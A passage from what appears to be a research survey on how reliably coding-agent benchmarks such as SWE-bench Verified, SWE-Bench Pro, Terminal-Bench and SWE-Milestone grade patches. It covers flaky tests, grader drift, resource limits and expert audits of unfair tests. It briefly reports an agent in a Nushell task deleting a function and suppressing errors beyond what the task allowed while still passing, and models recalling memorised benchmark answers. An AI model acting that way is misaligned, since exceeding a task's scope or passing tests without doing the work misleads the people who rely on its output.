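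- The P2F rate under the reference patch is at most 0.026%.
- Each graded milestone has at least one F2P or N2P test.

The P2F rate is reassuring about the reconstruction. If the new order had left out code that many existing tests need, far more than 0.026% of them would probably have started to fail. The rate is less informative about individual F2P tests, partly because Deng, Chen and colleagues don't state the denominator. A natural choice would be the number of tests that passed before the milestone. The paper gives an average of 6,218 P2P tests, and 0.026% of that is about 1.6 tests per milestone.

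That average gives each repository equal weight, and the repositories differ greatly:

| Repository | Milestones | Average F2P tests | Average P2P tests | 0.026% of P2P tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| go-zero | 23 | 2.2 | 1,812 | 0.5 |
| Dubbo | 12 | 1.1 | 6,924 | 1.8 |
| ripgrep | 11 | 1.3 | 1,057 | 0.3 |
| Nushell | 13 | 7.6 | 4,736 | 1.2 |
| Element Web | 18 | 7.1 | 5,235 | 1.4 |
| Navidrome | 9 | 3.0 | 1,452 | 0.4 |
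| scikit-learn | 12 | 97.2 | 22,308 | 5.8 |

The last column shows how many P2F tests per milestone the limit would allow, not a measured number. For Dubbo, a Java framework, this is 1.8, which exceeds its average of 1.1 F2P tests. If Dubbo did have 1.8 P2F tests per milestone, all due to chance, the earlier argument would predict 1.8 accidental F2P tests, more than the total. Either Dubbo's rate is well below the limit, or its P2F tests mostly have other causes, or the flaky-test filter had already removed many of the accidental F2P tests.

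The paper also doesn't state whether the researchers measured the rate before or after that filter. If they measured it after, most of the remaining P2F tests probably fail consistently, because a flaky test is unlikely to pass three times before the fix and fail three times after it. A test that fails 10% of the time has less than a 0.1% chance of doing so. The remaining P2F tests would then point to reconstruction errors or intended changes, and their number wouldn't be an estimate of how many F2P tests are accidental.

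The removal of so few flaky tests doesn't settle the matter, since three runs miss most tests that rarely fail.

### How broken tests affect an agent's score

Deng, Chen and colleagues count agent P2F tests as part of a score that gives partial credit. For each milestone, they calculate:

- recall = fixed / required
- precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1)
- score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

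"Required" is the number of F2P tests, "fixed" is how many of them the agent makes pass, and "broken" is the number of P2P tests that fail with the agent's code. The added 1 prevents division by zero when an agent neither fixes nor breaks any tests. The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low.

Suppose a milestone has 17 required tests, and the agent fixes 12 of them and breaks 3 P2P tests. Recall is 12/17, or 0.706. Precision is 13/16, or 0.813. The score is 0.755. If two more P2P tests fail because they are flaky, precision falls to 13/18, or 0.722, and the score falls to 0.714, even though the agent didn't cause those two failures.

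Chance failures lower the score more when a milestone has few required tests. If an agent fixes all 17 required tests but two flaky tests fail, it scores 0.947 instead of 1. With only one required test, the same two failures lower the score to 0.667. This matters for Dubbo and ripgrep, whose milestones have on average little more than one F2P test and thousands of P2P tests that could fail by chance.

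Precision also doesn't measure what proportion of existing behaviour an agent preserves, because its formula compares the number of broken tests with the number of fixed tests and doesn't include the size of the P2P list. An agent that breaks three of 6,218 P2P tests preserves 99.95% of them, but its precision in the first example is 0.813.

Deng, Chen and colleagues also report the share of milestones that agents fully resolve, using the same all-pass rule as SWE-bench. Under that rule, one chance failure makes an otherwise perfect result count as a failure, whereas under their other score an agent that fixes all 17 tests still gets 0.973. Reporting both measures is useful, and separating recall from precision fits Wu and colleagues' advice to report separately whether an agent reproduces the fix and whether it preserves existing behaviour.

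### Why precision levelled off

Deng, Chen and colleagues tested 12 models from late 2025 and early 2026. The highest score was 38.03%, from Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenHands agent framework. The highest share of fully resolved milestones was 13.37%, from Gemini 3 Pro. When agents started each milestone from the correct reference code instead of their own earlier work, the best scores were above 80%. On scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% when it started from the reference code and 21.1% when it built on its own work.

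During the continuous runs, cumulative recall kept growing almost linearly, while precision levelled off. Agents kept adding the requested features, but damage to existing ones accumulated. *EvoClaw*, an article by Deng and Chen written under the benchmark's earlier name, fits a curve for Opus 4.6 that levels off at a score of about 45%. This figure is extrapolated beyond the observed milestones, so it is much less certain than the measured scores.

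Flaky tests can't explain most of the gap, because they would also cause failures when agents attempt the milestones separately, and scores there are high. The separate runs serve as a baseline, much like running identical code twice. Their scores may somewhat overstate how easy the milestones would be for a new agent, because annotators revised the task descriptions after watching a strong agent fail. But agents received the revised descriptions in both settings, so the revisions don't account for the difference.

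A test that fails late in a sequence may have been broken earlier. If an agent breaks a test in its third milestone and never repairs it, the test can count as broken again in the fourth. Deng, Chen and colleagues followed individual broken tests through later milestones and found that inherited failures, along with tests that could no longer run, made up a growing share of the problems. Precision therefore levels off because of both new faults and old ones that agents failed to repair.

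Some of the faults are small. In one Dubbo milestone, the agent had to make a component skip a certain kind of parameter. It wrote a reasonable check but put it in the function that decides whether to accept a parameter instead of the one that processes it, which caused three P2P tests to fail.

### Stable tests can still be wrong

A low reference P2F rate is evidence that a suite gives consistent results and that the reference patch doesn't break it, but not that the tests check the right things. For example, an F2P test may require a function name that the task description doesn't mention. Such a test can give the same result in every run, so neither reruns nor the P2F rate will reveal the problem. A later audit found such hidden naming requirements in SWE-Milestone.

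Tests that are too lenient don't raise the P2F rate either, whether the change is the reference patch or an agent's. In Nushell, a command shell, one milestone required a specific part of the compiler to report an error when a program uses `break` or `continue` outside a loop. Deng, Chen and colleagues describe an agent that deleted the function that detects this and suppressed the errors more widely than the task allowed. The tests still passed because another part of the compiler happened to catch the misplaced statements.

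SWE-Milestone couldn't match 527 test names to a runnable test, so further problems may have gone undetected. If those tests never ran, they couldn't go from pass to fail, even if the reconstructed code or an agent's patch broke the behaviour they check.

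## Re-running graded patches to see whether verdicts hold

Rerunning the reference patch shows how a task's tests behave on that patch alone. Published scores depend on verdicts on agents' patches, and anyone who has those patches can grade them again and compare the verdicts.

Comparing reruns of a patch with its recorded verdict can reveal an unstable verdict, where the same patch passes one run and fails the next. It can also reveal drift, where the reruns all give the same verdict but it differs from the recorded one. It may not reveal an error in the grader, because a wrong test command or a faulty parser can produce the same wrong verdict every time. Finding such an error requires a patch whose correct verdict is known, such as the reference patch or the empty patch.

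Suppose the web server in the invented example worked reliably when the builders made the lists, so test 5 became a pass-to-pass (P2P) test, but the server's owner later shut it down for good. The grader originally marked Patch A as resolved but now rejects it every time. The verdict has drifted, although the patch and the test are the same and the reruns show no flakiness.

### Re-running 1,929 evaluations

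Ding and colleagues re-ran part of the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), a coding agent that repeatedly rewrites its own code and tests each new version on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The archive holds 6,006 evaluations of 245 versions on 200 tasks. Some versions come from two restricted variants of the DGM, one without self-improvement and one without open-ended exploration.

The researchers chose 15 versions, which had 1,929 evaluations in total. These were the eight versions of the full system that had attempted the whole set of tasks, plus the highest scorers from each variant. They graded every patch three times with four CPUs and three times with a quarter of one CPU, to imitate a crowded machine. Each run had a fresh container with 8 GiB of memory and no network access. All 11,574 runs finished.

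DGM removes an agent's changes to test files before grading, so re-running the stored patches unfiltered would have tested code that DGM never graded. Ding and colleagues rebuilt this filter and checked that the size and checksum of all 6,006 filtered patches matched the archive.

With four CPUs, two of the 1,929 evaluations gave mixed verdicts, both from the same Sphinx task. They were also the only two whose majority verdict changed when they were run with a quarter of a CPU. If the evaluations were independent, the 95% upper limit on the share with mixed verdicts would be 0.33%. But evaluations of the same task share the same tests, so it is safer to count tasks. One of the 200 tasks was unstable, which puts the 95% upper limit on the share of unstable tasks at 2.35%.

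Three runs are a weak check on any single verdict but more informative across many patches. The archive lists 769 of the re-run evaluations as resolved. If each of those patches failed 1% of gradings by chance, about 23 of them would have received mixed verdicts. The other 1,160 evaluations reveal less about flaky tests, because a patch that fails for a lasting reason will keep failing whether or not the flaky tests pass.

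All of these evaluations come from Django, Sphinx and Astropy, with 1,399 from Django. Projects that do more networking could be less stable. *SWE-PolyVision* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks that involve images, reports a smaller check that graded 20 fixed patches five times each, and again no verdict changed. If a patch failed 10% of the time, five runs would have a 41% chance of exposing it, so this check could only have found fairly frequent failures.

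### Verdicts that drifted

For 23 evaluations (1.19%), all six reruns contradicted the recorded verdict. They came from four tasks:

| Tasks | Evaluations | Recorded verdict | Reruns | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Astropy task | 7 | Not resolved | Resolved | The revised P2P list omits a test that the archived runs hadn't passed |
| Two Sphinx tasks | 9 | Resolved | Not resolved | Required tests fetch a web address, and the reruns had no network |
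| One Django task | 7 | Not resolved | Resolved | Unknown |

The Astropy change concerns a test listed as `test_compose_roundtrip[]`, with empty brackets where the input's identifier would normally appear. The test disappeared from the P2P list in one public copy of SWE-bench Verified in August 2026, but another copy, which DGM's code uses, still lists it. Two people grading the same patch can therefore get opposite verdicts if they download different copies.

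The Sphinx verdicts changed because the researchers disconnected the network. Reconnecting it might restore the recorded verdicts, so these nine cases show a difference in grading conditions more than decay over time.

One of the researchers repeated all 11,574 runs on a second machine, and 99.49% of the verdicts matched. The seven patches for the Django task passed all 42 runs on the first machine but failed all 42 on the second, as they had in the archive, with similar database errors. Ding and colleagues didn't find the cause and can't tell which verdict is correct. If they had used only the first machine, six consistent reruns of each patch would have made the archived verdicts look wrong.

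The researchers also graded all 1,929 patches on the second machine using container images rebuilt by October 2026, and 16 majority verdicts (0.83%) differed from those obtained with the older images on the same machine. Eight of these were for Astropy patches that failed every run in the old images and passed every run in the new ones. The old images contain pytest 7.4.0 and the rebuilt ones pytest 7.1.2, and the old logs show errors in the test suite. The pytest version is a likely cause, but nobody tested this by changing pytest alone. If it is the cause, the grader was wrongly rejecting these eight patches, and rerunning them in the old images would not have revealed the error. The other eight changes involved timing-sensitive or otherwise unstable tests.

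Upgrading the grader can have a much larger effect. SWE-bench 5.0.2 found no usable results in any of the 6,006 archived logs because the logs lack the markers it requires around the test output. After Ding and colleagues added the markers, version 5.0.2 gave every patch the same verdict as the 2024 version.

Drift is more common when tasks depend heavily on outside services. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks for agents, and found that 12 tasks (13%) had drifted since release because software packages, web pages or online services had changed. Inexpensive language models often disagreed about which tasks had drifted, so the researchers relied on rerunning the reference solutions. This method would miss a change that breaks other solutions but not the reference solution.

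### Why the best agent stayed the best

Ding and colleagues also checked whether the changed verdicts would alter the archive's conclusions about which version of the full system is best and how the three variants rank. The best version of the full system had resolved 100 of 200 tasks and the runner-up 87. The best version without self-improvement had resolved 23 of 59 tasks (39%), and the best without open-ended exploration 14 of 60 (23%). Both conclusions held in every comparison, including one that applied all 23 changed verdicts at once.

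Two unstable verdicts could not have closed the gaps between the systems. It would have taken 13 changed verdicts to bring the runner-up level with the best version, and seven to bring the variant without self-improvement level with the full system.

The 23 changed verdicts came from only four tasks, because drift usually affects a task for many agents at once. Two of these tasks changed only from failure to success, and the other two only from success to failure, so no version could gain or lose more than two tasks. Even if the best version had lost two and the runner-up had gained two, the lead would still have been nine. In fact, the gains and losses canceled out for both versions.

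The researchers knew the margins beforehand and predicted that the conclusions would hold, so their result helps little in judging close contests. It also doesn't cover the choices DGM made during its search. According to the released code, a new version has to solve four of its first ten tasks before it gets a fuller evaluation. One wrong verdict there could eliminate a version and everything DGM might have built from it. The recorded scores don't consistently fit that rule, so nobody can reconstruct those choices from the archive.

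### Grading SWE-Bench Pro offline

In a separate study, Ding and colleagues regraded patches that the official SWE-Bench Pro v1 grader had accepted, to see whether disconnecting the network would cause rejections. They reproduced the official verdict for 281 patches under conditions that imitated network access. The imitated-access and offline conditions were identical for the 222 patches in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. Only the remaining 59 patches, written in Go and drawn from 25 tasks, tested the effect of going offline, because only they could need downloaded modules.

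Although all 59 patches passed, the true rejection rate could still be several percent. If the rate is r and the patches are independent, the chance of seeing no rejections is (1 − r)⁵⁹. That chance is 5% when r is 4.95%, so 4.95% is the 95% upper limit. The researchers had set out to detect a rate of 3%, and ruling it out would have taken 99 patches without a rejection. Patches for the same task often need the same modules, so they may not be independent. Counting the 25 tasks instead of the patches gives an upper limit of 11.3% for the share of tasks with a rejection.

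An extension to 63 more Go tasks was inconclusive. Two agent patches each failed one of three offline runs, possibly because the network was disconnected. But the reference patch for one of those tasks crashed in the same way in a run that had all the modules it needed. The crash can therefore happen without the offline setting, though that setting may make it more frequent.

The researchers also regraded 112 patches that the official grader had rejected, each from a different task, and nine (8%) passed every run. Of the 292 accepted patches that they could check properly, 11 (4%) failed to reproduce their verdict. They didn't investigate why the nine rejected patches passed, but rechecking only accepted patches would miss such cases.

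### What the reference patch can miss

In the earlier example of stored Go modules, all 11 reference patches passed, but six of 15 accepted agent patches failed. Disconnecting the network without the store had made the reference patch fail on eight of the 11 tasks, so a builder who relied on the usual controls would have considered the store a success.

The reference patch was a poor control because the researchers had built the module store around it. Repeating the runs wouldn't have helped either, since each of the six patches failed all three times. The patches came from four models and three tasks, so the problem wasn't specific to one model.

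Ding and colleagues recommend regrading previously accepted patches whenever someone changes a grader. Regrading takes computing time but no new human judgments. It shows which verdicts changed, but not whether the original ones were right. If the old tests wrongly accepted a patch, a stricter grader that correctly rejects it will look faulty.

### When a new grader fails its own controls

The reference patch remains a quick way to find a broken grader. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, wanted to score an agent after each of four rounds of revision. SWE-bench's grader runs once at the end, so they wrote their own. Before using it, they ran it on the reference patches for 50 tasks sampled from SWE-bench Lite, and 23 (46%) failed:

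| Cause of failure | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The grader used pytest for Django and SymPy, which have their own test commands | 9 |
| The names of parameterised tests didn't match the names on the lists | 7 |
| An older version of pytest rejected an option that the grader used | 3 |
| Colour codes in the output confused the parser | 3 |
| A test that needed the network never finished | 1 |

An agent that solved every task would have scored 54% with this grader. All 23 failures occurred consistently, so rerunning them and accepting any success wouldn't have raised the score.

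Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues stress that the 46% figure does not estimate how many SWE-bench tasks are defective. The wrong commands, the unsupported option and the parsing mistake, all faults in the new grader, account for 15 failures. SWE-bench publishes suitable test commands and parsers that the researchers could have reused. They repaired what they could, removed all Django and SymPy tasks, and added replacements whose reference patches passed. The resulting set of 55 tasks may be easier than SWE-bench Lite as a whole.

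Similar faults can affect training. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports that bugs in the software managing the coding model's sandboxes corrupted the grader's output for about 6–7% of training samples. This could reward the model for a failed attempt or penalise it for a successful one. Separately, downloading many large container images nearly filled the machines' disks, which slowed some runs until they timed out.

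Existing graders can be much more dependable. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examines three benchmarks in which agents try to make code faster. Of 740 reference patches, all run three times on each of four types of machine, 734 (99.2%) produced a usable score every time. A usable score shows that the grader ran, but not necessarily that it measured speed accurately.

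### Leaving out tasks that don't run

Evaluators often exclude tasks they can't run reliably. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, the research organisation Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 tasks. The other 16 don't run reliably on its systems, typically because they need a network connection or a project is incompatible with the specified library versions. Epoch AI also amended the test list of one task it kept.

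Other evaluators have used different subsets. OpenAI evaluated GPT-5 on 477 tasks, and Anthropic evaluated Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489 before fixing the remaining tasks for later releases.

The exclusions probably have little effect on scores. Epoch AI calculates that GPT-5 Mini would score 59.8% on a public leaderboard without the 16 tasks, compared with 59.9% on all 500. A model that solved all 484 remaining tasks and none of the 16 would score 100% instead of 96.8%, the largest possible increase. For a model that solves 60% of the 484, excluding the 16 can raise its score by at most 1.9 points or lower it by at most 1.3. Changes this large are unlikely, since leaderboard agents had solved 11 of the 16 tasks at least once.

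### CPU, memory and time limits

In the DGM study, the patches were already finished, so limiting the CPU could affect only the tests. In an ordinary evaluation, the agent also works under resource limits, which can affect the patch it writes.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six limits on CPU and memory, using the same Claude model and tasks throughout. At the strictest setting, the system gave each container exactly the recommended resources and stopped it if it exceeded them. Infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of attempts at this setting. Allowing up to three times the recommended resources reduced the error rate to 2.1%, but the agent's score changed by no more than chance could explain. Many of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway.

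With no limits, infrastructure errors fell only another 1.6 percentage points, but the score rose by almost four, bringing the total gain over the strictest setting to six points. The agent could now succeed with methods that needed more memory. In one task, some models installed a large set of data-analysis libraries, which under strict limits exhausted the memory before they had written any code. A model that implemented the mathematics using only Python's standard library could still succeed. Scores under the stricter setting therefore partly reflected how sparingly an agent used resources.

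Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench, where allowing five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 tasks with ten attempts each.

Memory limits vary between developers. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) reports a limit of 8 GB for each SWE-bench task, while *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports 4 GB for each SWE-bench Verified task. Anthropic's result suggests that this difference alone would probably change a score by no more than a point or two, though the effect depends on how close the tasks come to the 4 GB limit.

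Time limits can matter more. Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of failed attempts on the repaired Terminal-Bench 2.1 ended because time ran out. They also compared two harnesses, the programs that let a model read files and run commands. With the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with one harness than with the other. Most of that gap disappeared when they allowed up to 32 times as long. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to five. Much of the original difference was in speed rather than the ability to solve a task, though speed may matter to users.

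Agents can also slow each other down when they share a machine. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared runs that had reserved resources with runs that competed for them. Competition raised some scores and lowered others. It is especially harmful when an agent must measure its code's speed, because a busy machine can make a good change look slow.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 responds to these problems by allowing eight hours for every task and enough CPU and memory that the limits shouldn't affect scores. Under its new version numbering, a change in the first number means that the agents need to be run again, a change in the second means that saved work needs to be regraded, and a change in the third means that old scores remain valid.

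### How large a score difference can be noise

Random changes in the grader's verdicts are unlikely to explain any but the smallest gaps between agents on SWE-bench Verified. The two unstable evaluations in the DGM study amount to two odd verdicts in 5,787 runs with four CPUs. At that rate, about one verdict would change by chance in every six evaluations of 500 tasks. This could reverse the order of two agents one task apart, but not erase a lead of several points.

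The uncertainty is larger when two laboratories run the benchmark separately. For a model that solves about 60% of tasks, drift like that in the DGM study could move the score by one point, different memory limits by 1.5 points, and Epoch AI's choice of tasks by up to 1.9 points. The total would be about 4.5 points if all three acted in the same direction, but they will usually cancel out in part. A gap of one or two points may therefore well come from the setups. A gap of ten points needs another explanation, which could still be a different harness or a badly broken grader, so laboratories should report the reference-patch results with their scores.

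Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than three points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 unless the evaluators have matched and documented their resource limits. Scores can differ by six points between the strictest limits and none, and different time limits can produce larger gaps. Scores also vary by chance between tasks and attempts. *Terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that 24 of 25 pairs of neighbouring agents on the leaderboard were too close to tell apart statistically.

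Noise of this kind doesn't explain most of the change in scores after the repairs to Terminal-Bench. Buchanan and colleagues evaluated 19 agents before and after repairing 28 tasks. Scores changed by up to 12 points, but no agent moved more than three places in the ranking, because most of the faults had affected many agents. Five tasks accounted for about 63% of the total change in success rates on the repaired tasks. Agents had often solved these five correctly, but the tests rejected their solutions and would have done so in every rerun.

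## Expert audits of tests that reject correct patches

A fail-to-pass (F2P) test that gives the same result in 10,000 runs can still reject correct patches, because a developer wrote it to check one particular fix.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two such tasks. In pylint-4551, a user reports that pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, ignores type hints, which note what kind of value a variable holds. The original developer's solution added a function called `get_annotation`, which the test file imports but the issue never mentions. If an agent puts the same logic in a function with a different name, the import fails and none of the tests in the file can run. The import must also fail before the fix, so SWE-bench's filter for import errors should have removed this task, but evidently it didn't.

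The second task, sympy-18199, concerns `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)`, a function in the mathematics library SymPy that looks for whole numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user reported that it misses x = 0 when p divides a exactly. For example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should include 0, because 0⁵ and 289 both leave a remainder of 0. The developer's pull request fixed this and two other issues, and made the function work when p isn't a prime number. The agent receives only the issue about the missing root, but the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the reported fault correctly and then failed the tests for the other two issues.

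OpenAI calls the pylint tests narrow because they enforce an implementation detail that a correct patch needn't share. It calls the SymPy tests wide because they check functionality that the description doesn't specify. In both cases the description doesn't match the tests, so a builder can fix the task by changing either one.

Hidden tests can be fair if the task description states the requirements they check. *Relic* (2026), a paper on teams of cooperating agents, argues that builders may keep the individual test cases secret but should tell the agent every requirement. Suppose a description asks for correct handling of all valid JSON, a common data format. A hidden test can then fairly use a JSON file the agent has never seen. A test that requires a third format is unfair if the description asks only for JSON and CSV support.

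### How OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified

In 2024, OpenAI drew 1,699 tasks at random from SWE-bench and had 93 developers with Python experience screen them. Each developer first had to pass a trial based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labeled. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the issue was too vague and whether the F2P tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings and discarded any task with a 2 or 3 on either question, or with another major problem.

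Under this rule, 61.1% of the tasks had unfair tests and 38.3% had vague descriptions. One of them, scikit-learn-14520, is about a function that ignores its `copy` argument. The test requires a warning that the argument is deprecated, in the exact words the developers settled on while discussing the pull request. In total, OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the sample. It chose 500 of the roughly 540 remaining tasks for SWE-bench Verified, taking as many of the hardest as possible and choosing the rest at random.

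Taking the worst of three ratings removes many sound tasks as well as unfair ones. If each developer wrongly flagged a sound task 10% of the time, three independent ratings would discard 27% of the sound tasks. If each developer overlooked 30% of unfair tests, all three would miss only 2.7% of them. OpenAI called its filter probably "overzealous" and accepted the loss. The 61.1% is therefore the share of tasks that at least one of three developers flagged, and the share with tests that reject good patches may be much lower.

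The screening removed tasks that agents couldn't solve. The best score with the model GPT-4o rose from 16% on SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Solve rates also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the screening removed unfair tasks and did not only favour easy ones.

### Why OpenAI stopped using it

In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It took the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. A separate team checked every problem they reported. The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%), of which 49 had narrow tests, 26 had wide tests, and seven had other problems.

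OpenAI chose the audited tasks because a strong model had failed them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 61.1% from 2024 comes from a random sample of unscreened tasks and a much stricter rule, so the closeness of the two figures doesn't mean that the screening achieved nothing. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of all 500, but the true share could be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. The tests for those tasks accept some patches but could still reject others that are correct.

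Audits that cover only the tasks an agent failed will find a higher rate of flawed tests as agents improve, even if the benchmark stays the same. Suppose 10% of tasks have tests that no agent can pass. These tasks make up 18% of failures for an agent that solves half of the other tasks, and 69% for an agent that solves 95% of them.

OpenAI's other reason for abandoning the benchmark was that models had seen some of the answers during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, django-14725, requires an `edit_only` parameter that the issue doesn't ask for, and in its written reasoning the model recalled roughly which version of Django had introduced it. Passing a test with a hidden requirement can therefore be evidence that a model remembers the answer. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models from different companies, and each could reproduce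 parts of some reference patches or task descriptions.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Five months later, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter read each task's description and tests along with models' attempts to solve it, and picked out 286 suspicious tasks. Two groups then reviewed those 286 separately:

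- Agents built on OpenAI's Codex examined the project's files, ran tests and studied failed attempts. After several such reviews of each task, a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731.
- Five engineers reviewed each task. They first formed an opinion from the description, the tests and the reference patch, and only then looked at the automated analysis. They identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

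OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%. Unlike the 59.4%, this is a share of the whole public benchmark, but it assumes that the 445 tasks the filter cleared are sound. Any broken task among them would raise the rate. The estimate could also be too high, because the engineers knew the tasks they were reviewing were under suspicion. Mixing in some tasks that the filter had cleared would have shown how often engineers call a sound task broken.

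Tasks whose tests are too lenient also count as "broken". The engineers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%. The share of tasks whose tests reject correct patches is therefore lower than 30%, unless the filter missed many such tasks.

Agents can still pass some of the tasks labeled "broken". The best model had solved 80.3% of the public tasks, or about 587. That must include at least 105 of the 249 tasks that the engineers considered broken, even if the model solved all 482 that they considered sound. Lenient tests probably explain some of these passes. In others, the model may have guessed a hidden detail, worked it out from the surrounding code, or remembered it.

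OpenAI published the totals but not a verdict for each task, so other researchers can't remove the tasks it considers broken. *One to More, More to One* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, removed 113 of the 731 tasks, relying only on published evidence about individual tasks. OpenAI's audit provided that evidence for only one of the 113. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that no one should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail that includes the hidden requirements the tests assume and a second score on any cleaner subset.

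### Repairing SWE-Bench Pro

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, October 2026) presents a repaired version of the same 731 tasks. It defines a valid task as one where every solution that satisfies the description passes and every other solution fails.

Two audits of all the tasks followed two earlier rounds of checks and repairs. In the first audit, an agent compared each task's description with its tests and reference patch without running anything, and a human auditor reviewed the results. This audit flagged 161 tasks. In the second, four combinations of model and agent program attempted every task, and a language model judged whether each failure was the agent's fault or the task's. This flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that the first audit had missed. Some hidden requirements are hard to notice until a capable agent writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it.

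Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours judging the 200 flagged tasks. If a hidden test checked some behaviour that the reference patch added, the description had to state that behaviour, but without revealing how the reference patch achieved it. The engineers never changed a test to match a description. If the fault lay in the tests themselves, they normally removed the task. A final review then made changes to 340 more tasks. Altogether, the team repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, which left 642:

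| Main defect | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the description doesn't state | 119 | 22 |
| Description contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Description gives away part of the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Grader or container decides the result regardless of the patch | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
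| **Total** | **391** | **89** |

The 480 tasks make up 66% of the benchmark, but not all of them had necessarily produced wrong verdicts. For 223 of them, the only specific change was to grading files, such as a narrower test command, and the 15 repairs under "other" fixed no defect. Unstated requirements and contradictions, the two defects most like narrow and wide tests, account for 156 tasks, or 21% of the benchmark.

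Most repairs to descriptions were short. In one task from vuls, a security scanner, the agent had to list the applications installed on a Mac. The description required names to be preserved exactly, so when an application's name was unreadable, agents reported the name of its folder, `Sample.app`. The hidden test expected `Sample`, because the reference patch removes the `.app` ending. No agent had solved this task in the audit, but all five systems the researchers compared solved it once the description mentioned the ending.

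Dan and colleagues followed up 27 repaired task descriptions. Of these, 18 were for tasks that every agent in the audit had failed, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of those tasks. The tests stayed the same, so information missing from the original descriptions probably explains most of the earlier failures, although some of the leading systems are also newer than those in the audit.

A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, checked each repair by writing a solution from the new description alone. The team released the repair only if that solution passed the hidden tests. But one solution is a small sample. If the tests still rejected a fifth of correct solutions, a single blind attempt would miss the problem 80% of the time.

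### Faults in the grader

The largest group of defects in SWE-Bench Pro, covering 16 of the removed tasks, came from F2P lists that named a whole test file instead of individual tests. One entry, for example, covered everything in `CalendarUtilsTest.js`, so a patch failed if any test in that file failed, even an old, flaky one unrelated to the task. If the list named individual tests, a benchmark builder could drop a flaky one and keep the rest of the file.

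Three more tasks had containers that made grading impossible. In one, from the access-control tool Teleport, the required test needed a program that wasn't installed. The test runner skipped the test, and the grader counted the skip as a failure for every patch.

Dan and colleagues repaired other faults without removing tasks:

- **Narrower runs.** The grader for Go projects had run every test in the repository. Limiting it to the packages that contain the listed tests, in 253 tasks, ended a series of time-outs and memory failures. The team also restricted 231 tasks to the listed tests alone.
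- **Fewer workers.** A tool that runs Python tests in parallel had started up to 128 workers for small test files and then crashed without running anything. The researchers limited it to four workers in 239 tasks, and applied the same limit to another test program in 83.
- **Better parsers.** In 47 tasks, the parser for the JavaScript runner Jest had assigned tests to the wrong file and missed failures. It had also cut off test names at the first parenthesis, which can give two tests the same name.
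- **Clean test files.** If an agent edited a data file that the test patch also changes, the test patch sometimes couldn't be applied. This cost two models 44 runs, including some with correct patches. The new grader restores such files first.
- **No leftover compiled code.** Python saves compiled copies of its source files and reuses them if the source seems unchanged. An agent that temporarily put its changes aside could leave an old copy behind, so that the grader tested the original code instead of the patch. The new grader deletes these copies.

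Narrowing a run to fewer tests doesn't weaken the grading as long as the listed tests still run, because the others don't count toward the grade. It can change the result of a test that depends on what ran before it, so the controls need repeating afterwards. In the finished benchmark, all 642 tasks pass with the reference patch and fail with the empty patch.

The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, then resolved 99.4% of the tasks, failing only four. Ten other systems scored between 87.2% and 99.1%. The low number of failures also limits how flaky the new grader can be, since about 13 tasks would have failed if chance failures had rejected 2% of correct patches. Each task was solved by at least one leading system, so none of the remaining tests is impossible to pass.

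Opus 5 was one of the two models that attempted every task during the audit, so a task was more likely to be repaired or removed if Opus 5 failed it. This may have raised its score. The effect can't be very large for every audited model, because a version of the other model, GPT-5.6, came sixth with 95.5%, behind several models that weren't used in the audit. Models may also have seen the projects' original fixes in training, which the repairs don't prevent.

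### Finding hidden requirements automatically

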